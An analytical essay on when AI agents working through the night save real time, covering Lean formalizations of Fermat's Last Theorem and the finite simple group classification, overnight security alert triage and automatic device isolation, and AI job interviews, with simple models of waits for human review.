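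Axiom gave its agents an initial plan of the whole proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published this plan as an interactive map in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the plan has 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. Cureton and colleagues list 31 contributors, so people probably did more of the planning than in the Fermat runs, though the list doesn't show how many hours they worked.

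The agents also had to deal with mistakes in the original proof. Most were minor, such as misprints, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published work. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. A step in a 1986 proof of it was false, and nobody had noticed for almost 40 years, according to 机器之心's *数十agent,24天挑战数学界巨型工程,还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026). Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification, and proved a new theorem to fill the gap.

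Repairs like that may need an expert who is asleep when the problem comes up. If all 34 problems had come up at random times and had to wait for someone working office hours, the waits would have averaged 15.2 hours and totaled 517 hours, nearly as long as the whole project. The project would have been delayed by much less than that, because agents with 380 tasks can usually work on other tasks while one is waiting.

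A group at Tsinghua University in Beijing is working on the same classification with a system called FormaTheoria, which stops when it finds something doubtful in the published proof and asks a person to decide (韩, 2026, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*). Between January and August 2026, the system formalized four major theorems in about 994,000 lines. Axiom's agents wrote roughly 350 times as many lines a day, but the pauses can't explain a gap that large, because limiting a system to 40 hours a week would reduce its output by at most a factor of 4.2. The two projects also used different methods, and probably very different amounts of computing power.

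FormaTheoria's longest single run lasted 9.17 days, so it must have included nights and a weekend. Its users seem to have benefited from the extra hours while still deciding the doubtful points themselves. Running independent tasks in parallel made the system 4.2 times as fast as running them one at a time.

### How much calendar time the extra hours saved

Eleven days of nonstop work are 264 hours, and 24 days are 576. The table shows how long each project would have taken if its agents had needed to stop for human approval. It assumes that Axiom's agents ran around the clock, as Anthropic's did, and that reviewers answered at once.

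| Stops for people | Agent hours per week | Fermat's Last Theorem | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 168 | 1.6 weeks | 3.4 weeks |
| Every 24 hours, on working mornings | 120 | 2.2 weeks | 4.8 weeks |
| Every 8 hours | 80 | 3.3 weeks | 7.2 weeks |
| Every few minutes | 40 | 6.6 weeks | 14.4 weeks |

The figures of 6.6 and 14.4 weeks are upper limits. They imply savings of 5 and 11 weeks, but only if the alternative was approval every few minutes, which makes little sense when Lean checks every step. A team that wanted to direct its agents would more likely do so once each working day. Compared with that schedule, running the agents nonstop saved about 4 days on Fermat's Last Theorem and 10 days on the classification.

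For the Fermat run, even the smaller saving depends on whether the agents could work through weekends without Peng's instructions. The log doesn't include the times of those instructions, so we can't work out the longest stretch without one. At least one member of the team was still following the project at 22:25 on the final Monday, and asked in the team's chat whether the whole theorem was done. For Axiom, any pauses in the agents' work would reduce both savings. If the agents had been idle for a quarter of the 24 days, the remaining 432 hours would fill 10.8 office weeks, and the largest possible saving would fall from 11 weeks to just over 7.

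The work that followed the Fermat run reduces the relative gain further. Anthropic announced the proof on September 4, 18 days after the agents finished and 29 days after the project's launch. If the agents had worked only in office hours and the later work had taken just as long, the project would have taken about 64 days. On that assumption, running day and night made the whole project 2.2 times as fast, compared with 4.2 times for the agents' run alone.

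The agents' speed helped both projects far more than their longer working hours did. A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024) thought people had no hope of formalizing the classification because the proof was so long. Formalizing one part of it, the Feit–Thompson theorem, had taken 15 people six years. Even at 40 hours a week, Axiom's agents would have needed only 14.4 weeks for the whole classification.

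Comparisons with human work on Fermat's Last Theorem are less exact. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has a five-year grant to formalize it, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* contrasts those five years with Claude's 11 days. But the grant covers a first stage that assumes some results from the 1980s. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard also explains that the agents followed an account of the original proof from 1995, while the Imperial project is formalizing a more modern one.

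### What people still have to check

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, so a person has to make sure it's the intended statement. If someone had typed Fermat's Last Theorem for n = 4 instead of every n above 2, the agents would have had a far easier job, and Lean would have accepted their proof. People need to check the statement before they go home, because otherwise the agents could spend the whole night, or all 11 days, on the wrong theorem.

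A mathematician can check the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in minutes, because it is one line about whole numbers and Lean's main library of mathematics, Mathlib, already had its own version to compare it with. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because its statement refers to 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones, which all need definitions. At half an hour for each of the 44, a mathematician would need 22 hours, or almost three working days. That is short compared with the 24-day run that would follow, and agents could meanwhile start on parts of the proof that don't depend on those definitions.

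On Lean's leaderboard for AI systems, people also review each new problem before it is listed, and a program then checks the solutions automatically.

The definitions and statements inside the proof need much less human attention. An odd definition halfway through can't weaken the Fermat result, because the final statement doesn't mention it and Lean checks everything between that statement and the axioms. People need to check the intermediate theorems only if they want to use them elsewhere. Many of these theorems in Anthropic's proof cover only the special cases it needed, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems.

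A program can also check which assumptions the proof rests on. Lean lets an author leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, so someone has to check that none remain. Prove2Me had checked each theorem separately, and its final "proved" mark didn't guarantee that all the pieces fitted together. Anthropic therefore recompiled every theorem the next morning, and a day later built the whole proof as one project. That build fails if the proof contains a "sorry" or uses anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The build takes just under six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores, so it could run overnight. Two outside checking tools later accepted the proof too.

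Making the proof useful to other mathematicians is slow work that can wait for working hours. About two weeks after the run, Anthropic asked Claude what would keep the proof out of Mathlib. Claude reported that the proof has no comments, that about a fifth of the lines in its files duplicate code elsewhere in the proof, and that one basic result appears in over 300 files. Updating Lean and Mathlib to newer versions meant changing 26% of the proof files.

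Mathlib's volunteers already had more than 2,600 open pull requests in mid-2026, and the library's rules require contributors to understand everything an AI has written for them. Reading the 13 million lines of the first Fermat proof at one second a line would take about 90 working weeks. The second proof is one seventh as long and would take about 13 weeks, so shortening a finished proof may be a better use of the agents' next few nights than starting another.

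## Work that arrives at night: security alerts, outages and customers

A warning that someone has broken into a company's network is worth much less by morning because the intruder keeps going, whereas a finished proof is worth as much at 9:00 as it was at 3:00. Network faults and customers' requests also arrive at all hours. For this kind of work, an agent's value at night depends on how much harm waiting would do, and the number of hours it runs is a poor measure of that.

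### Attacks outside office hours

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money to unlock them. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) analyses 661 cases that the security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers launched 88% of the ransomware and carried out 79% of the data thefts outside business hours in the victim's time zone.

Much of that would happen by chance, because 118 of the week's 168 hours, or 70%, fall outside what Sophos counts as normal working hours (8:00 to 18:00, Monday to Friday). Hour for hour, attackers were about three times as likely to launch ransomware outside working hours as during them, and 1.6 times as likely to steal data. The launches were spread almost evenly over the seven days, so a company that added cover only at weekends would miss most of them. Sophos sells round-the-clock monitoring and has an interest in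 these figures, but the pattern is strong. In 321 attacks since 2023, 37% began between 23:00 and 3:00, which is 17% of the day.

Intruders can also move quickly. CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, reports that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first access to another system, which is known as the "breakout time". The fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes, according to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026). Some criminals break in and pass the access to another group. Google found that this handoff took eight hours three years ago and now takes 22 seconds (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

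The table applies these figures to a break-in at 23:00 on a Monday. Active Directory is the Windows service that controls a company's accounts and permissions. CrowdStrike and Sophos studied different attacks, so the rows don't describe one typical intrusion.

| Event | Time after the break-in | Clock time |
|---|---|---|
| Average breakout (CrowdStrike) | 29 minutes | Monday, 23:29 |
| Median first attempt on Active Directory (Sophos) | 3.4 hours | Tuesday, 2:24 |
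| Reviewer arrives | 10 hours | Tuesday, 9:00 |
| Typical data theft (Sophos) | 78.8 hours | Friday, 5:50 |

The reviewer arrives long after the intruder has reached other machines, but typically days before any data leaves. Someone who acted on the alert on Tuesday morning could still prevent much of the damage. Often nobody does, since the attacks in Sophos' data went undetected until about 1.9 hours after the theft. Once ransomware starts running, there is less time to respond. If it begins encrypting files at 1:00, it can run for eight hours before the office opens.

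### Automatic handling for most cases, a person for the rest

A company can let an agent handle the cases it is sure of and send the others to a person. Suppose every case goes through an automatic step that takes time L. A share p ends there, and the rest wait a further W for a person. The mean time is then:

L + (1 − p)W

If L is 5 minutes, p is 90% and W is 15 hours (roughly the mean wait at a gate that comes up at a random time), the mean time is 5 + 0.1 × 900 = 95 minutes, or about 1.6 hours. Nine in ten cases take 5 minutes and the tenth takes just over 15 hours, so no case takes the mean time.

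| Set-up | Mean time |
|---|---|
| As above | 95 minutes |
| Automatic step takes 1 minute instead of 5 | 91 minutes |
| Agent handles 95% of cases instead of 90% | 50 minutes |
| Someone on call answers in 30 minutes instead of 15 hours | 8 minutes |

Making the agent faster hardly helps. Phoning an engineer at night about one case in ten does far more.

*From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026) describes a large example of this arrangement, Microsoft's cloud network, which has over 12 million devices and about 3,000 incidents a day. Common types of incident used to take an average of 10.2 hours to resolve. Over about 18 months, Microsoft moved from scripts and fixed rules to AI recommendations, then to agents that act alone. The agents now resolve 96.6% of "qualified" incidents without a person, in an average of 5 minutes. The number of incident types they may handle grew from 12 to 47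 in six months.

Malik calls this a 122-fold improvement, but the figure covers only the incidents that agents resolved alone. If the other 3.4% still took a further 10.2 hours, the mean for all qualified incidents would be 26 minutes, about 24 times as fast as before. If only half of all incidents qualified, the mean for the whole network would be about 5.4 hours. Microsoft already had engineers on call, so the old 10.2 hours wasn't a wait for the office to open, and most of the gain must come from faster diagnosis and repair at any hour.

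In a companion paper, Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, sets out when the system hands an incident to a person:

- The repair could affect more devices or services than a set limit allows.
- The agents' confidence in their diagnosis or plan is too low.
- The incident looks very different from earlier ones.
- One of the agents doesn't respond in time.

The system saves a device's settings before changing them. A separate agent then checks the result, and the system restores the old settings if the repair fails. If the agents fail too often on one kind of incident, they automatically lose some of their authority over it.

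The agents made unnecessary repairs in under 5% of cases. At 1,000 incidents a day, that could mean up to 50 unnecessary repairs, so the limits and saved settings are very important. Malik reports that none of these repairs affected customers and that the agents caused no severe incidents. These are a Microsoft engineer's results for Microsoft's own system, and they apply only to the kinds of incident the company had already cleared for automatic repair.

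### Sorting alerts overnight

Security teams receive far more alerts than attacks, and much of their work is *triage*, deciding which alerts to close and which to investigate further. Google Cloud says its triage agent processed over 5 million alerts in a year and cut a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds. That would save about 2.4 million hours, a year's work for some 1,200 analysts, if people would otherwise have examined every alert, but they would surely have skipped many. Analysts keep control of "critical, high-impact actions", according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*.

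Speed is of little use if the agent closes alerts about real attacks. In two-day test runs for *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model closed about 90% of false alarms, cutting them from 33 a day to about 3. But it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which it could see evidence of an attack, so the analysts' queue had no alerts left for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the system had detected.

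Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, found similar failures when they gave five common agent designs 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The designs missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. Agents often closed an alert because a search for related activity found nothing, although they might have searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. One design corrected 25 wrong decisions this way but overturned 132 right ones.

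The researchers then built a system called AIDA, which uses three agents. One commits to a decision, another challenges it without sharing the first one's reasoning, and a third judges between them. The judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

The test was easier than it looks from those numbers, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A simple filter that flagged every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Nobody would have known in advance which rules to choose, but AIDA's result is still only weak evidence that it could find a subtle intrusion.

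Even accurate triage does little to stop an attack at night. Suppose AIDA takes 5 minutes per alert and the alerts it passes on wait 15 hours for a person. The mean wait across all alerts is then about 2.8 hours. But AIDA passes on 97% of the attack alerts, so the mean wait for those is 14.6 hours, nearly as long as with no agent. The analysts start the day with a much shorter list, but the intruder has still had the whole night. To shorten the wait for attack alerts, the agent has to act against the attack or wake someone.

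### When to act before a person reviews

Microsoft's security software, Defender, can now act by itself. CyberExperts' *128 seconds to disruption* (2026) describes an attack on the company QNET in which Defender cut an infected device off from the network in 128 seconds. Cyber Security News reports that security staff didn't need to do anything during that time, and that Microsoft saw no further downloads or attempts to spread. The response was much faster than the average breakout time, but it took more than four times as long as the fastest breakout. This is a single success that the vendor chose to publish.

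Isolating a device is fairly easy to undo. According to Microsoft's release note, reproduced in devicebase's *(Preview) Automatic attack disruption can now isolate compromised devices from the network* (2026), Defender isolates a device only when it detects with high confidence that an attacker is using it. The isolation is temporary, the device stays connected to security services, and staff can release the device at any time.

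*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes deciding how much autonomy an agent should have over an action by considering the action's consequences, whether people can reverse it, how urgent it is, how well they can verify it, and whether an attacker might manipulate it. The case for acting before review is strongest when the action is reversible, an independent check supports it, and a person would respond too late.

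A simple cost comparison shows how these considerations combine. Let q be the chance that the attack is real, D the damage that acting now would prevent compared with waiting for a person, and F the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting now is worthwhile if qD is greater than (1 − q)F, which means:

q > F/(F + D)

Suppose waiting until 9:00 would allow $1 million of damage. If isolating an office laptop at 1:00 costs $100 in lost work the next morning, acting is worthwhile even at a 1 in 10,000 chance that the attack is real. If the action stops a factory until 9:00 and costs $500,000, the chance has to be above one in three. Automatic action is easier to justify at night than during the day for an office laptop, whose owner is asleep, but not for machines in a factory or hospital that works through the night. When waiting does no extra damage, there is no reason to act before a person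 has looked.

The formula needs a good estimate of q, and a second agent improves the estimate only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Let b be the first agent's chance of making an error on a given case, and t the checker's chance of missing that error. Averaged over all cases, the chance that an error gets past both is:

E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E means the average, and the covariance, Cov, is positive when both agents tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose neither agent fails on the easy half of cases, and each has a 20% chance of failing on the hard half. Each fails 10% of the time overall, so multiplying the averages gives a figure of 1% for cases where an error gets past both. The true figure is half of 20% × 20%, or 2%.

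Ghanem argues that models with similar training tend to share blind spots, and that fixed rules or formal checks can be more independent for the faults they cover. But Tsegai and colleagues found that separating the agents' reasoning helped even without a different model. AIDA's judge corrected 31 wrong decisions and overturned no right ones.

### False alarms and night staff

Real attacks are so rare among alerts that even an accurate system can act mostly on false alarms. If one alert in 1,000 is real and the system wrongly acts on 1% of the harmless ones, it disrupts about ten working machines for every attack it stops. Tech Jacks Solutions warns that a false alarm in Defender can disconnect a production workstation without an analyst reviewing the alert. Attackers may also try to trigger these defences on purpose. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender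 for Endpoint* (2026) cites a warning from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that an attacker could in some conditions turn these defences against the company's own users.

Fast action also can't stop attacks that the software doesn't recognise. Tech Jacks Solutions notes that an intruder who logs in with a valid account may never trigger isolation. This gap is serious because compromised identities, including stolen and guessed passwords, were the root cause of 67% of the cases in Sophos' data.

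The other objection is that many companies already have people watching at night, so the alternative to an agent isn't a 15-hour wait. Sophos (2026) recommends round-the-clock monitoring, which it sells. In its cases, attackers went undetected for a median of 2 days in the networks of customers with this service, compared with 5 days where a company called in the response team. Night cover probably explains some of the difference. But companies that pay for monitoring may have better security in other ways, and those that call for emergency help may do so only once the damage is obvious.

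More than half of the organisations in Sophos' data have 250 employees or fewer. Few organisations of that size could afford the 4.2 full-time reviewers that constant cover requires, so a shared monitoring service is more realistic for them. Even if no other alerts are waiting, an analyst at such a service who takes 30 minutes to examine an alert finishes just after the average intruder has moved to another system.

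Night staff are therefore most useful when combined with automatic action. The agent can isolate a machine immediately, and the analyst can decide within half an hour whether to reconnect it. In the factory example, a false alarm would then stop production for 30 minutes instead of eight hours and cost about $31,000. The threshold at which acting first is worthwhile would fall from a 33% chance of a real attack to 3%.

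### Customers and job applicants

Customers also lose time by waiting, though usually with less at stake. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that check the identity of people applying for a consumer credit product. The checks took several days by hand, but the agents resolved about four in five cases on the same day. Most of that gain would remain if the agents ran only in office hours, because applicants had been waiting days, not just overnight.

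The agents repeatedly demanded extra checks from customers who no longer needed them, because an outdated policy remained in their store of documents. An internal audit eventually found the problem. Reviewing each hard case in the morning might not have revealed it, since the agents were following the outdated policy correctly.

AI job interviews are a more direct test of whether people want a service at night. Ribbon, which sells interviews conducted by an AI voice, reports in *The 1am Job Interview Is Already Here* (2026) that a quarter of interviews take place between 22:00 and 2:00 local time, and more than 35% of those for manufacturing jobs. ThePrint gives the exact share as 24%, and Allwork.Space's *The 1 A.M. Job Interview Is Emerging As AI Takes Over Screening* (2026) says the data come from more than 500 companies. Michelle (2026) repeats Ribbon's figure in *24% Of AI-Generated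 Job Interviews Go Down After-Hours*, but it covers only those four hours. It leaves out interviews at 19:00 or on a Saturday afternoon, so the share outside office hours is presumably much larger.

Ribbon explains that parents are free once their children are asleep, shift workers can't leave a factory floor for a call, and people with jobs don't want to be interviewed at work. The higher share in manufacturing fits this explanation, but the time of an interview doesn't show whether the applicant would otherwise have dropped out. SocialTalent's *1am Interviews Solve a Scheduling Problem, Not a Trust Problem* describes a candidate, Tim Millard, who did an interview at 21:30 because the invitation left the time open and he wanted to get it done. He might just as easily have done it the next day.

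The 24% sets an upper limit on the benefit. If none of the late-night candidates could have managed another time, the late hours raised the number of interviews from 76 to 100, or by 32%. If half of them could have, the gain was 14%, and if all of them could have, the late hours changed only when the interviews took place, not how many there were. Ribbon's customers could find out which case is closest to the truth by offering some randomly chosen applicants only daytime slots and counting how many never complete an interview.

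Using an AI interviewer can also drive applicants away. Fortune (2026) reports that four in ten candidates had dropped out of hiring rounds that required an AI interview. An employer that lost 40% of its applicants would hold fewer interviews even with the full 32% gain, but any one employer probably loses a smaller share, because the 40% includes everyone who has ever dropped out of such a round. Fortune's *AI recruiters could be the unlikely solution to career catfishing* (2025) describes research in which applicants interviewed by an AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by a recruiter, though the research did not compare times of day.

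Employers can also offer interviews outside office hours without AI. Fortune (2024) describes human interviewers doing this and suggests that Saturday mornings could be enough to attract more applicants. An AI makes late hours much cheaper to offer, but hiring teams at Ribbon's customers still review each interview and decide who goes forward. An applicant who finishes at 1 a.m. gets no decision before the office opens, so any time saved comes from not waiting days for a free slot in a recruiter's calendar.
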